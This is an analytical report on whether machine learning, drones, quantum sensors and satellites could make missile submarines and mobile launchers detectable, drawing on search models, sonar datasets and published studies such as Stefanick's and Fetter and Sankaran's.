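To train a network to identify vessels, researchers cut recordings into clips a few seconds long and turn each clip into a picture of frequency against time. They then adjust the network until its outputs match the known vessel types, and test it on clips not used in training.

Much of the public research uses two collections of ship recordings. ShipsEar, from 2016, contains 90 recordings made on the Atlantic coast of Spain, covering 11 types of vessel such as ferries, fishing boats and tugs. DeepShip, from 2021, contains about 47 hours of sound from 265 ships off the Pacific coast of Canada, divided into cargo ships, tankers, tugs and passenger ships. ShipsEar reported about 75 percent accuracy in sorting its recordings into five groups with an older statistical method. DeepShip reported about 78 percent with a neural network. Other researchers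 have since reported scores above 90 percent on both collections.

These scores depend heavily on how the experimenter divides the data. If clips from one recording appear in both the training set and the test set, the network can do well by recognizing that day's background noise or one particular engine. A harder test uses only ships that are absent from the training set, and an even harder one also uses a different stretch of sea. Military use would resemble the hardest test, with an unfamiliar submarine trying to stay quiet in unfamiliar water.

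There is little public evidence on that version. Stefanick found no comprehensive analysis of how well these networks perform as noise and sound conditions vary by time and place. He also notes that the published algorithms still get worse when the signal is weak relative to the noise, as it normally is for a missile submarine. Experiments with images suggest why a change of waters could matter. Fetter and Sankaran cite a comparison in which networks trained on images with one kind of distortion recognized such images better than people did, but did very poorly on images with another kind.

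Neither ShipsEar nor DeepShip contains a missile submarine, and even a navy's secret archive may hold few good recordings of modern ones. There are few of these boats and they keep away from other vessels, so listeners can rarely record them. A recording made as a boat leaves port may not match its sound on a slow, deep patrol. A recording can serve as a labeled example only if someone knows which boat made the sound, and a repaired pump or new propeller can later change that boat's tones.

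One way around the shortage of submarine recordings is to train a network only on ordinary ocean sound and have it flag anything unusual. This may produce many false alarms, because whales, storms and unfamiliar fishing boats are unusual too. Another option is to create artificial recordings from a physical model of the submarine and the sea, but any errors in the model carry over into the recordings.

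The defender has better data because a navy can record its own submarines whenever it likes, and fixed sensors in its home waters collect years of background sound and reliable records of which vessels were there. Stefanick therefore expects neural networks to help a state protect its missile submarines somewhat more than they help an opponent find them. The defender can also play a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy. Over distance, shallow water removes the high frequencies that might expose the recording, and a network that has learned the submarine's sound well could mistake the recording for the submarine.

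### Quieter submarines in a warmer ocean

Submarines are getting quieter, and Stefanick doubts that gains from algorithms can keep up. The noise gap between American submarines and their rivals has narrowed. In 2009, the US Office of Naval Intelligence rated Russia's Borei-class missile submarines as only marginally noisier than the attack submarine Severodvinsk. A US general told Congress in 2021 that the Severodvinsk type was nearly as quiet as American submarines. Estimates disagree about China's submarines. In 2009, the same American office rated the Type 094 as easier to detect than Russia's Akula-class attack submarines, while Chinese sources described it as about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. More recent Chinese sources say that the newest version is quieter still. A retired US Navy intelligence officer testified in 2018 that the Navy could not be highly certain of finding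 China's missile submarines once a crisis had begun.

But quieting has diminishing returns. Once a submarine is quiet enough and the surrounding sea noisy enough, quieting its machinery further hardly shortens the range at which an enemy can hear it. Stefanick expects new designs over the next 20 years to reduce detection ranges only slightly, and he thinks good maintenance will matter more than major redesign. So with detection ranges already short, navies probably can't match each improvement in algorithms with an equal reduction in noise, as they could when their submarines were loud.

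Climate change will also affect how far sonar can hear, because the speed and path of sound depend on the temperature and salinity of the water. *Climate Change and Military Power*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, used a computer model of underwater sound to compare transmission loss in 1970–1999 with projected conditions in 2070–2099. It covered three areas in the North Atlantic and three in the western Pacific:

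| Area | Projected effect on detecting submarines by sound |
|---|---|
| Greenland Sea | Moderately harder |
| Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay | Significantly harder |
| Atlantic near Tenerife | Modest change |
| Sea of Japan | Moderately harder |
| Philippine Sea | Moderately harder |
| South China Sea | No significant change |

On these projections, warming would help submarines crossing the open Atlantic more than Chinese submarines in the South China Sea. The simulations did not include Russia's bastions in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. They also changed only sound transmission, though sensors and ship traffic, which raises the noise level, could change too. The projected period begins in 2070, so the results show a slow trend that cannot offset better algorithms in the next few years.

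### Wakes on the sea surface

Because sonar ranges are short, some analysts expect navies to turn to signals other than sound. An essay from City St George's, University of London, argued in September 2025 that networks of intelligent machines will make even the quietest submarines harder to hide. One of its examples is synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can record small changes on the sea surface. SAR uses the motion of an aircraft or satellite to form detailed images, day or night and through cloud.

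A moving submarine pushes up a slight hump of water, leaves turbulence behind it and disturbs the boundaries between layers of warm and cold water. Some of these effects reach the surface. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a fast submarine at shallow depth makes surface waves 0.1 to 0.2 meters high. A satellite might detect these in its most detailed mode, but that mode covers so little sea that the operator must already know where to point it. The satellite's resolution is about ten times worse when it scans large areas. A submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 kilometers an hour) at a depth of 100 meters makes no detectable surface waves.

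Other parts of the wake may last longer than the waves. Chinese researchers who simulated radar images of submarine wakes found that the chance of detection drops sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or when the wind is strong. American and Soviet scientists worked on the problem from the 1970s, and Stefanick knows of no public evidence that a satellite radar can find slow, deep submarines reliably with few false alarms. Secret success is possible, but the physics makes it unlikely against a submarine that can choose its speed and depth.

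Machine learning could help where a submarine still leaves some trace. A wake may extend across many pixels of an image, so a neural network could detect it by adding up faint evidence along its length, even if no single pixel reveals it. The network would also have to reject the wakes of surface ships and natural waves beneath the surface. Training examples would have to come mostly from simulations or from a navy's own submarines. The easiest submarines to detect would be attack submarines moving fast through shallow water, which again favors a state defending its home waters.

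### Magnetism and gravity

A steel submarine slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field, and aircraft have long carried magnetometers to detect this. The distortion does not depend on the submarine's speed, but Stefanick puts the usual detection range at only about 1,000 meters. That range includes both the aircraft's altitude and the submarine's depth.

Quantum magnetometers measure magnetic fields through the behavior of atoms or superconducting circuits, and can be extremely sensitive. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a bachelor's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Coy, 2025), explains that their advantage in range is much smaller than their advantage in sensitivity. A submarine's magnetic distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive reaches only about 2.2 times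 as far (the cube root of ten). Some proponents claim a range of 6 kilometers, where the signal would be 216 times weaker than at 1 kilometer.

Natural fluctuations in the earth's magnetic field are often a bigger obstacle than sensor sensitivity. Fetter and Sankaran write that these fluctuations are many orders of magnitude larger than the weakest field that the best superconducting sensors can measure. Machine learning could help, for example by using several magnetometers to predict the natural background and subtract it. But the cube law limits software as well as hardware, so an algorithm that removed 90 percent of the remaining noise would multiply the range by only about 2.2. A missile submarine could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys, and a more sensitive system would detect more of them.

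Gravity sensors would be harder to fool, since a decoy cannot easily imitate the gravitational effect of a large submarine, but their range is even shorter. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an ideal quantum sensor with no noise could detect a missile submarine at about 300 meters. An algorithm might help distinguish the hull from a ridge of sand on the seabed, but the searcher would already have to be within that distance.

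Quantum technology may help submarines more than it helps those trying to detect them. A submerged submarine cannot receive satellite navigation signals, so it estimates its position from its own movements, and the errors accumulate. Fetter and Sankaran think quantum sensors could make this method far more accurate within 10 to 20 years. Submarines would then need fewer position updates and have less reason to come near the surface.

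### Lasers from orbit

A lidar sends out short pulses of laser light and measures the light that reflects back. Blue-green light penetrates seawater better than radar does, so a lidar using it can detect objects below the surface. China has proposed an ocean research satellite, Guanlan, that would carry a lidar. Its scientists described the mission as a step toward a "transparent ocean", which alarmed some Western analysts.

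Stefanick calculates what a satellite would need to hunt submarines with a laser. According to a published model, each pulse needs about 1 joule for enough light to return from the water to orbit. A satellite travels about 7,000 meters a second, and a submarine is only about 10 meters wide. To hit the submarine with three pulses while passing over, the laser would have to fire about 2,000 times a second. That means an output of about 2 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts or more for military laser weapons.

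Clouds would still block the lidar beam, and they cover between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait on average, depending on the season. A classifier could learn to distinguish a hull from a school of fish if enough light came back, but it could not recover light that the clouds and water had absorbed. Using quantum effects in the laser would not help much either. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that it would add 70 meters to the range of a very low-power lidar, and note that a stronger ordinary laser is an easier way to see farther.

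### Two forecasts of a transparent ocean

Despite these limits, Bradbury, Bainbridge and seven colleagues judged in *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study for the Australian National University, that the oceans are "at least likely" to become transparent in most circumstances by the 2050s. By this they meant that other states will be able to detect missile submarines there. They used Intelfuze, software that intelligence analysts use to turn uncertain and conflicting evidence into probabilities. They assessed broad areas of science that might produce new ways of detecting or hiding submarines, rather than particular sensors.

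Bradbury and colleagues' argument holds only if detection improves faster than concealment. Western navies made their submarines orders of magnitude quieter during the Cold War, but the researchers expect no such progress again. They judge that new countermeasures would only lower the probability of detection from "very likely" to "likely". They also expect favorable geography, such as the narrow passages that helped the West in the Cold War, to lose much of its importance.

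Sanchez (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, published in *International Security*. He examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar processing can improve detection. He calls this improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades.

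The two studies disagree partly because Sanchez asks what known technologies can do, while Bradbury and colleagues also try to allow for future discoveries. The limits on range described above support Sanchez's answer, but the shortcomings of today's sensors do not refute Bradbury and colleagues. Their probabilities, however, rest on expert judgments about poor and sometimes speculative data, and the software cannot make those judgments more reliable. They are right that quieting is approaching its useful limit. But for the ocean to become transparent, someone must also find a signal that reaches much farther than the known ones, and decades of research on detecting submarine wakes with radar have not publicly produced one.

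*Climate Change and Military Power* reports that people who have hunted submarines don't take the idea of transparent oceans seriously, while some academics and journalists do. The specialists know the practical difficulties best, although many have worked for navies with an interest in believing that their submarines are safe. For the next decade or two, Sanchez's forecast has much better support. The 2050s are less certain, and missile submarines entering service in the 2030s should still be on patrol then.

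## Could sensor networks and drones follow a whole submarine fleet?

Sensor networks and drones will probably not be able to follow a whole submarine fleet within the next two decades. Sensor networks can detect submarines passing through a strait, and drones will make these networks larger and cheaper. But a disarming strike requires knowing the positions of all the missile submarines at the same moment. Finding the last one takes far longer than finding the first, and the attacker must keep track of the others in the meantime.

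### Searching for a moving submarine

A searching submarine covers a strip of sea as it moves. The width of the strip, called the sweep width, is about twice the distance at which the submarine's sonar can detect a target. Multiplying the sweep width by the submarine's speed gives the area it searches in an hour.

If the target stays still, the searcher can work through the area in parallel strips, like someone mowing a lawn, and will find the target by the end. But a moving target can wander into a strip that the searcher has already covered. The searcher can never rule out any part of the area for good, so each hour of searching has the same small chance of success as the hour before. If *T* is the time needed to cover the whole area once, the chance of having found the target after time *t* is

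P = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

This chance is 63 percent after *T*, 95 percent after about 3*T* and 99 percent after about 4.6*T*. It never reaches 100 percent, even if the submarine moves at random and its crew does not know that anyone is looking.

Stefanick applies this model to an area of 3 million square kilometers, roughly the size of Russia's or China's patrol waters. Five missile submarines are at sea, each in its own region of 600,000 square kilometers. Ten American attack submarines hunt them, two to a region. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometers an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometers, so it searches a path 20 kilometers wide and covers 20 × 10 = 200 square kilometers an hour. A pair covers 400 square kilometers an hour, so it takes 600,000 ÷ 400 = 1,500 hours, or about 63 days, to cover 600,000 square kilometers.

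The hunters would therefore find all five submarines in 63 days if the submarines stood still. If the submarines move at a few kilometers an hour, each pair needs about 180 days for a 95 percent chance of finding its target. The chance of finding all five in that time is only 77 percent, because five separate searches must succeed. Rounding the 63 days to 60 gives these figures:

| Length of search | Chance of finding a given submarine | Chance of finding all five |
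|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 1% |
| 60 days | 63% | 10% |
| 120 days | 86% | 48% |
| 180 days | 95% | 77% |
| 240 days | 98% | 91% |

Most of the assumptions favor the hunters. They know the boundaries of each patrol region, they have no false alarms, and nobody attacks or distracts them. The assumed detection range is also generous, since the Chinese estimates for the Miyako Strait put a towed array's range against a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 kilometers. At 2 kilometers, every search would take five times as long, and reaching 95 percent would take about two and a half years.

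Machine learning would shorten the search by extending the detection range. A 3-decibel gain in sonar processing would multiply the range by 1.4 to 2, cutting the search from 180 days to between 90 and 130. The submarines would still have at least three months in which to fire. More hunters would also help, but assigning ten to Russia and ten to China would already take 20 of the US Navy's roughly 50 attack submarines.

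### Trailing submarines from port

A navy can avoid searching the ocean for missile submarines by waiting outside a port and following each one as it leaves, as American crews sometimes did in the Cold War. Stefanick considers this the most plausible way to threaten a fleet. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Navy should follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol closely enough to sink it before it could launch.

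Trailing every submarine at sea would take a large share of the US Navy's attack submarines. If five Russian and five Chinese boats were at sea, the Navy would need ten attack submarines trailing them at all times. If it needed three boats to keep one on station, because the others were in transit or under repair, it would have to commit 30 of its 50. In a war over Taiwan, it would want the same submarines to sink Chinese ships and protect aircraft carriers.

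Trailing is also harder than it was against noisy Soviet boats. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but usually not its distance. To a stationary listener, a submarine 5 kilometers away moving at 5 kilometers an hour can produce the same sequence of directions as one 10 kilometers away moving at 10. To tell them apart, the listener must change course and see how the directions shift, a method called bearings-only tracking. It works best when the hunter can move faster than its target without giving itself away. Stefanick thinks that American submarines are very unlikely to regain their old advantage in quietness, and that long covert trails are unreliable without it.

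While a hunter searches a bastion for a missile submarine, the defender can search for the hunter, which may pass a seabed sensor at any time. Suppose both searches are random, and the hunter would take 60 days on average to find the submarine, while the defender's sensors would take 30 days on average to find the hunter. The defender would then succeed first two times out of three. If the same odds applied in five separate regions, with one hunter in each, the chance that all five hunters would succeed first would be about 0.4 percent.

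A vessel that successfully trails a missile submarine can still be exposed. The submarine can follow a planned route past friendly sensors, which brings anything behind it within their range. Cold War analysts called this delousing. The crew can do it without knowing whether anyone is following them.

### Could drones take over the trail?

Underwater drones risk no crew and cost less than attack submarines, so a navy could afford many more of them. Their main weakness is how little energy they can store. Stefanick cites a study from China's Dalian Naval Academy that calculated the endurance of a large drone with an improved hydrogen and oxygen power source. The drone could travel about 2,780 kilometers in about 12 days at 9.3 kilometers an hour. At 19 kilometers an hour, it would run out of energy after 560 kilometers, or about 30 hours.

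A two-month patrol would therefore take about five drones in succession, even if the submarine never sped up. Nobody would know in advance where each handover would happen, because the submarine would set the route. Stefanick assumes that a trailing drone can signal to another one up to 10 kilometers away. To keep a replacement within range anywhere in a patrol area of 10 million square kilometers, a navy would need a grid of drones 10 kilometers apart. At one drone per 100 square kilometers, that is about 100,000 drones, plus more in transit and under repair.

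The number of drones needed depends on how far they can communicate covertly, not on how far each can travel. Because the grid covers an area, the number falls with the square of the communication range. A range of 100 kilometers would require 1,000 drones, while 5 kilometers would require 400,000. Stefanick considers even 10 kilometers too far, because the submarine could probably detect an acoustic signal loud enough to carry that distance.

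A different design might avoid this limit. *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* (Baker, 2024) suggests that drones could surface to send reports, or pass them through underwater data stations. A drone that surfaced could use a satellite link to call a replacement from 100 kilometers away. But it would lose contact with the submarine while surfacing, and the replacement would need about 11 hours to arrive. By then, a submarine moving at 5 kilometers an hour could be 55 kilometers from the reported position. Two drones might solve this if they could coordinate quietly, with one following the submarine while the other surfaced. The estimate of 100,000 is therefore a strong argument against a relay that stays underwater, but other networks might need fewer.

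Noise is a problem for all of these designs. A drone's machinery makes it harder for the drone to hear the submarine and easier for others to hear the drone. Diesel engines give long range but are noisy. A small nuclear reactor would give much longer endurance, but Stefanick expects that quieting it would make the drone nearly as large and expensive as an attack submarine.

### Turning weak contacts into tracks

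A network could follow each submarine by detecting it at intervals and working out its path in between, without keeping a drone behind it. This depends on data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors into one estimate of what is where.

In the simplest arrangement, each sensor processes its own signals and, when it detects something, sends a short contact report with the time, an estimated position and the uncertainty in that position. A computer then forms a track by linking reports that could have come from one moving submarine. The track becomes less certain between contacts. A submarine last detected 24 hours ago, moving at up to 5 kilometers an hour, could be anywhere in a circle of about 45,000 square kilometers. One of the attack submarines in Stefanick's example would need more than nine days to search that circle once.

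The computer must also decide which track each new report belongs to, if any. False alarms make this difficult because a few can line up by chance and look like a moving submarine. Suppose sensors across a bastion of 3 million square kilometers produce 1,000 false alarms an hour at random positions. An hour after a contact, a submarine moving at up to 10 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within a circle of 314 square kilometers. On average, about 0.1 new false alarms will fall in that circle, so each hour will produce about 100 false pairs, ten false sequences of three contacts, and one of four. The computer can discard most of these by waiting for more contacts.

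At 10,000 false alarms an hour, about one new false alarm falls in each circle. A false track is then about as likely to continue as to end, and false tracks multiply faster than the computer can discard them by waiting for more reports. Real trackers also use the strength and frequency of each sound, so they have a different limit. Stefanick notes that, in theory, a tracking algorithm can fail even with unlimited computing once false alarms are dense enough. Better classification at the sensor can keep the density below that limit, but more computing at the fusion center cannot compensate for too many false alarms.

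A more sensitive approach is to combine the raw recordings before deciding whether anything is there. A sound too faint for any one sensor to report may stand out when a computer adds up evidence from several sensors along a possible path. This method, called track-before-detect, usually produces more accurate tracks and fewer false ones, but the sensors must send far more data than they would for contact reports.

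Sending data underwater is difficult because radio hardly penetrates seawater, and acoustic signals carry little data and can reveal the sender. Only a cable can carry large amounts of raw sound without interruption. The method that benefits most from heavy computing is therefore easiest to use with fixed sensors cabled to a friendly shore, and hardest to use with drones searching far from home.

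Stefanick is also cautious about AI. He acknowledges that deep neural networks have had stunning results in games, simulated combat and classifying images and sounds, but he expects only improvements in particular tasks at sea. He also discusses a suggestion by RAND researchers Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal that deception may turn out to be AI's most important military use. Generative models could produce false submarine sounds or radio traffic. But navies can already use recordings as decoys, so Stefanick expects generated sounds to be an improvement rather than a revolution.

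### Britain's network in the North Atlantic

Atlantic Bastion is Britain's plan to combine crewed ships with drones and sensors against Russian submarines. It is a surveillance program, not a patrol area for missile submarines as the name might suggest. In April, the Royal Navy (2026) held demonstrations of equipment from small and medium-sized companies. On 10 November 2026, the government announced a framework agreement with the company Ocean Infinity Solutions for the first phase, Atlantic Net. The Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* describes a network of sensors and uncrewed vessels that will give British warships and attack submarines earlier warning.

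The Royal Navy will buy the surveillance as a service. Under the plan in the Ministry of Defence's *Project Cabot* (2025), a contractor owns and runs the equipment, machine-learning algorithms sort the sound recordings, and the results go to a secure operations center on shore. The service should start in 2027, according to UA.News' *Britain will enlist private companies to search for Russian submarines*. SlashGear describes it as a stopgap until the navy can use its own vessels, by 2030.

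The Ministry of Defence says that Atlantic Net will operate across the North Atlantic, but it didn't say in its announcement where the sensors will go. One natural place would be the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, where SOSUS once listened for Soviet submarines. A gap like this is far easier to watch than an ocean, because the sensors only have to form a line. If each sensor had a range of 10 kilometers in every direction, 13 could span the 250-kilometer Miyako Strait, while covering 10 million square kilometers of ocean would take at least 32,000, even if their circles of coverage fitted together without gaps or overlaps.

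The budget would also suit a barrier better than an ocean-wide network, because £90 million divided among 100,000 drones would be £900 each. Britain plans to spend about £1.5 billion over four years on its wider mix of crewed and uncrewed vessels, but that money must also cover air defense and strike weapons.

A submarine detected in such a gap could still be lost afterward. Once it reaches the open Atlantic, the area where it could be grows every hour unless a ship, aircraft or attack submarine arrives in time to follow it. Russia's missile submarines can also fire from the Barents Sea without crossing the gap, so Atlantic Net will mainly affect attack submarines and the special-purpose boats that loiter near cables. The Ministry of Defence says the network will also help protect Britain's own nuclear deterrent.

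### China's seabed networks and a simulated hunt

China has placed surveillance systems on the seabed near Hainan Island, Qingdao and other important sites. Stefanick quotes a report that China completed a shore-based fiber-optic listening array in early 2010. In 2017, Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. These reports describe plans and construction, so they don't show how far away the sensors can detect sound or how many of them work.

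The sensors' location matters more than the budget. They are in or near the waters where China's missile submarines patrol, and an American attack submarine would have to pass them to hunt there. Sensors at the exits from these seas could also detect submarines entering or leaving. But American missile submarines patrol in the open Atlantic and Pacific, so a network in China's coastal seas would not find them.

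Some people cite a Chinese simulation published in 2025 as evidence that AI will change this. According to press reports, engineers led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute simulated a hunt in which AI combined sensor data and directed the search, and only about one submarine in 20 escaped. The result depends on the detection ranges and submarine behavior the engineers assumed. It is also most relevant to the last part of a hunt, because helicopters search small areas and need a starting location from another source.

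Even if the result held at sea, part of a fleet could still escape. If each of 11 submarines had an independent 5 percent chance of escaping, the chance that none escaped would be about 57 percent. The simulation suggests that AI could help a commander decide where to send helicopters and drop sonar buoys near a chokepoint or inside a bastion, but it doesn't show that anyone could detect a submarine in the open ocean in the first place.

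### The optimists' case for a transparent ocean

David Stupples, an engineering professor at City St George's, thinks sensors and vessels should be assessed together rather than one at a time. Hundreds of uncrewed surface vessels could share data and act together. A sound that is inconclusive by itself could become a confident detection when combined with magnetic, radar or temperature data. Algorithms could also learn how submarines navigate and avoid detection, and forecast where they will go. He suggests that the oceans may become as transparent to sensors in the 2030s as the skies became to radar in the last century.

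The forecasting idea contradicts the assumption of random search. If an algorithm could confine a submarine to a tenth of its patrol region, the search would take a tenth as long, and Stefanick's 180 days would become 18. But the algorithm would need records of past patrols to learn these habits, and a navy that seldom finds the submarines has few. A crew can also choose its route at random.

Stupples also proposes using ordinary internet cables as sensors. Distributed acoustic sensing sends light through a cable and measures tiny strains in the glass fiber, including those caused by sound. Thousands of kilometers of cable already lie on the seabed, so this could be much cheaper than laying new hydrophones. However, Stupples doesn't say how far away it could detect a slow, quiet submarine. A cable also runs along a single line, so it would be better at detecting a submarine crossing it than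 at following one across an ocean.

His best example of tracking is Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American surface vessel that he says has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods. A surface vessel can communicate by radio and doesn't need to hide, so it avoids the communication limit behind the figure of 100,000 drones. A state willing to be detected could try to use such vessels to follow each missile submarine from port. In peacetime, this may be the most credible use of drones against submarines in the open ocean. But each vessel would have to start following near the enemy's base, where escorts could interfere with it, and in wartime the enemy could sink it.

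Baker argues that submarines will struggle to detect small, slow drones, and that navies can improve drones faster than submarines. She expects drones to be able to track American missile submarines eventually, and tells planners to treat this as a question of "when". She acknowledges that drones still need better propulsion, energy storage and sonar, and that sending data from deep water in real time "remains a distant aspiration". Stupples also calls his own vision technically ambitious. Their case is strongest as a warning about the 2040s and beyond, since neither gives a calculation showing how a network would keep track of several quiet submarines at once.

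### Why the same tools may protect submarines better

Stefanick's main reply is that all of these tools are easier to use near home. A defender's drones can recharge at seabed stations and send data to shore by cable. They don't have to stay hidden, so they can use active sonar freely. One vessel or buoy can send out sound while silent receivers elsewhere listen for the echoes, and an intruder couldn't tell where the receivers were. Chinese aircraft can reach most of China's likely bastion waters within three hours, while enemy aircraft would have to survive Chinese air defenses.

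The defender can also deploy decoys. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised a drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a stated range of more than 1,400 kilometers. Stefanick notes that outsiders cannot confirm whether it works as advertised. If a hunter spent one hour investigating decoys for every hour of searching, the 180-day search would take 360 days. Each extra day would also give the defender's sensors another chance to find the hunter.

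A defender can also jam sensors with noise, cut cables, or destroy the surface vessels that relay data. Stefanick writes that Russia has developed specialized ways to disrupt seabed surveillance, and cites a 2021 report that cables of a Norwegian underwater network had been mysteriously cut. Remotely controlled mines could close the approaches to a port. To stop an enemy from attaching a tracking beacon to a hull, a navy can guard its submarines in port and inspect them with underwater robots before they leave.

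The attacker can use some of these methods too. *Fighting into the Bastions*, a 2023 Hudson Institute study that Stefanick discusses, recommends that the US Navy use decoys, jamming and drones to help its attack submarines enter defended waters. A cheap noisemaker could send the defender's ships in the wrong direction while an attack submarine slipped past. But once inside the bastion, the submarine must stay near its target for weeks, and the attacker's drones must travel much farther than the defender's to reach the area. Stefanick's claim that new technology favors the defender is therefore convincing for bastions, but less certain for a brief attack that begins before the defender has its sensors, mines and decoys in place.

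### Bastions and the open ocean

A bastion protects a fleet, but the enemy then knows roughly where to look. American missile submarines patrol alone in an area about ten times as large. With the same number of hunters, Stefanick's search would take about ten times as long, or roughly five years to reach a 95 percent chance of finding each boat.

Longer-range missiles are making bastions practical for China, as they did for the Soviet Union in the 1970s. China's newer JL-3 missile has an estimated range of 9,000 to 10,000 kilometers, enough to reach much of the western United States from the South China Sea or the Bohai Gulf. A submarine that stays there can avoid the sensors in the Miyako Strait. But it may have to remain in busy and often shallow waters, and the navy must keep ships and aircraft nearby instead of using them elsewhere.

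The two arrangements would also fail in different ways. A sensor that could detect quiet submarines from hundreds of kilometers away would threaten the American fleet most, because it has no escorts and relies on the size of the ocean to stay hidden. Even without better sensors, a bastion would become unsafe if its owner lost control of the air and sea above it, which could happen gradually in a conventional war. An American captain hunting Chinese attack submarines might also find a missile submarine by accident, and Chinese leaders might not believe it was an accident.

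Britain is more vulnerable than any of the three larger powers to an enemy finding a single submarine, because it relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear weapons and normally keeps only one armed boat on patrol. An enemy that found that boat would not have to find ten more, although Britain's other boats might still put to sea in a crisis. A network that detects Russian attack submarines before they reach the Atlantic could do more to protect Britain's deterrent than one that finds Russian missile submarines.

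## How much of the time can satellites watch a mobile launcher?

Unlike a submarine, a mobile launcher on an open road can be seen from hundreds of kilometers up by a satellite with the right sensor. But a satellite in low orbit can watch a place for only minutes on each pass, and each type of sensor fails in some common condition, such as in darkness, under cloud or when the launcher is parked. About 20 large radar satellites would leave gaps in coverage long enough for a launcher to drive off and hide. Several hundred might close most of those gaps, but they still couldn't see through trees or into tunnels.

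### What each type of satellite sees and misses

Imaging satellites have become cheap enough to fly in large numbers. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites, which each weigh 110 kilograms and cost less than $5 million. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the SkySats photograph a given target six times a day on average and show details half a meter across. Planet's smaller Dove satellites photograph the whole Earth every day, but at a resolution of 4 meters, so a launcher 18 meters long spans only four or five pixels.

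A camera needs daylight and a fairly clear sky, which it has over land about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the hourly weather for 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four were visible at once for less than 1 percent of the year, and three of the four for less than 10 percent. An attacker who must see a whole force at the same moment can't rely on cameras, however many satellites carry them.

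Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud, although heavy rain or snow can spoil its images. It shows stationary objects best, so it suits parked launchers. It shows fine detail only over a small area, as it does at sea, and it cannot image the ground directly below the satellite.

Moving-target radar (GMTI) detects vehicles by the frequency shift their motion causes. It can search a large area quickly, but it shows each vehicle as little more than a dot and loses any vehicle that stops. It also registers only motion toward or away from the satellite, so a truck driving across the beam disappears for a while. The main difficulty is the satellite's own speed. The ground moves past it at about 24,000 kilometers an hour, and the processor must pick out a truck moving 20 or 30 kilometers an hour relative to the ground. Canada's Radarsat-2 showed that this is possible from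 space by detecting cars moving at only 8 kilometers an hour.

Other satellites detect radio signals and locate the transmitter by triangulation, which works only if the crew transmits. The crew can use landlines instead, or make its signals harder to locate by sending very short bursts or changing frequency often. Fetter and Sankaran think an army could also deploy hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one.

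These sensors complement one another, and one radar can switch between imaging parked vehicles and detecting moving ones. But on a cloudy night, cameras can't see the ground and radio satellites can't locate a crew that isn't transmitting, which leaves only radar. No satellite sensor can see a launcher inside a tunnel.

### What 21 large radars could do

In the 2000s, the US Air Force planned a constellation of radar satellites that would take images and detect moving vehicles. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) simulated several versions. The largest had 21 satellites orbiting at 1,000 kilometers, each with a 40-square-meter antenna. The office estimated that building this version and running it for 20 years would cost between $66 billion and $94 billion.

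According to Fetter and Sankaran's summary of the results, these 21 satellites could image a given area at 1-meter resolution 20 to 40 percent of the time. The average wait for an image was 7 minutes. Under the most favorable assumptions, the satellites could detect fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time.

Those percentages count the time when at least one satellite is in position to look, assuming its operators don't need it for anything else. In practice, each satellite's battery could power the radar for only 30 minutes of every 105-minute orbit. The constellation could image about 1.27 million square kilometers of a region such as North Korea per day at 1-meter resolution, but only about 12,700 at the finer resolution of 0.1 meters. That is about the area of five of the boxes into which American planners divided Iraq for the Scud hunt in 1991.

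Detection of moving vehicles depended heavily on software. With cautious assumptions about signal processing, constellations with the 40-square-meter antenna could detect a truck moving at 18 kilometers an hour only 1 to 7 percent of the time, depending on the number of satellites. If the processing worked as well as theory allows, they could detect it 17 to 64 percent of the time. Better algorithms could therefore let the same satellites detect slow launchers much more of the time, but only when a satellite is in view.

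Detecting a vehicle was also much easier than tracking it. In the simulations, the satellites with 40-square-meter antennas followed a single vehicle for less than 4 minutes on average before they lost it or confused it with others nearby. Antennas of 100 square meters extended this to 5 or 6 minutes. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that none of the constellations it studied would be practical for tracking individual vehicles without help from other sensors.

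The study also tested an easier problem, in which an infrared satellite detects a missile launch and the radars must find the launcher before it drives away. A 95 percent chance of success required 35 to 45 satellites. Finding the launcher after a launch would be useful against Scuds, whose launchers can reload and fire again, but it would be too late for an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation.

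### Adding more satellites

The Congressional Budget Office fitted a curve to its simulations of imaging at 1-meter resolution. With *n* satellites, the share of time that at least one can image a given place is

access = 1 − e^(−0.0158*n*)

This is an average for latitudes between 60 degrees north and 60 degrees south. Every 44 satellites added to the constellation halve the remaining time out of view:

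| Satellites | Time in view of at least one |
|---|---|
| 21 | 28% |
| 44 | 50% |
| 88 | 75% |
| 150 | 91% |
| 290 | 99% |

Fetter and Sankaran use a figure of 88 satellites to watch a launcher 75 percent of the time. They raise the number to 300 for images with a resolution of 0.1 meters, which might make it easier to tell a launcher from an ordinary truck. At about $1 billion for each additional satellite, such constellations were far too expensive. Congress had already canceled an early version of the program over its cost.

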